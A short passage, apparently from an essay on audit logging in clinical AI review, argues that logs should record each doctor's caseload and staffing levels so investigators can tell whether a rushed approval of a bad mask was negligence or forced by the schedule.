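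Finally, the log should include how many cases the hospital assigned to each doctor and how many staff were on duty. If a doctor approved a bad mask after eight seconds, an investigator can then tell whether she had three minutes and didn't use them, or whether the schedule allowed only eight seconds.
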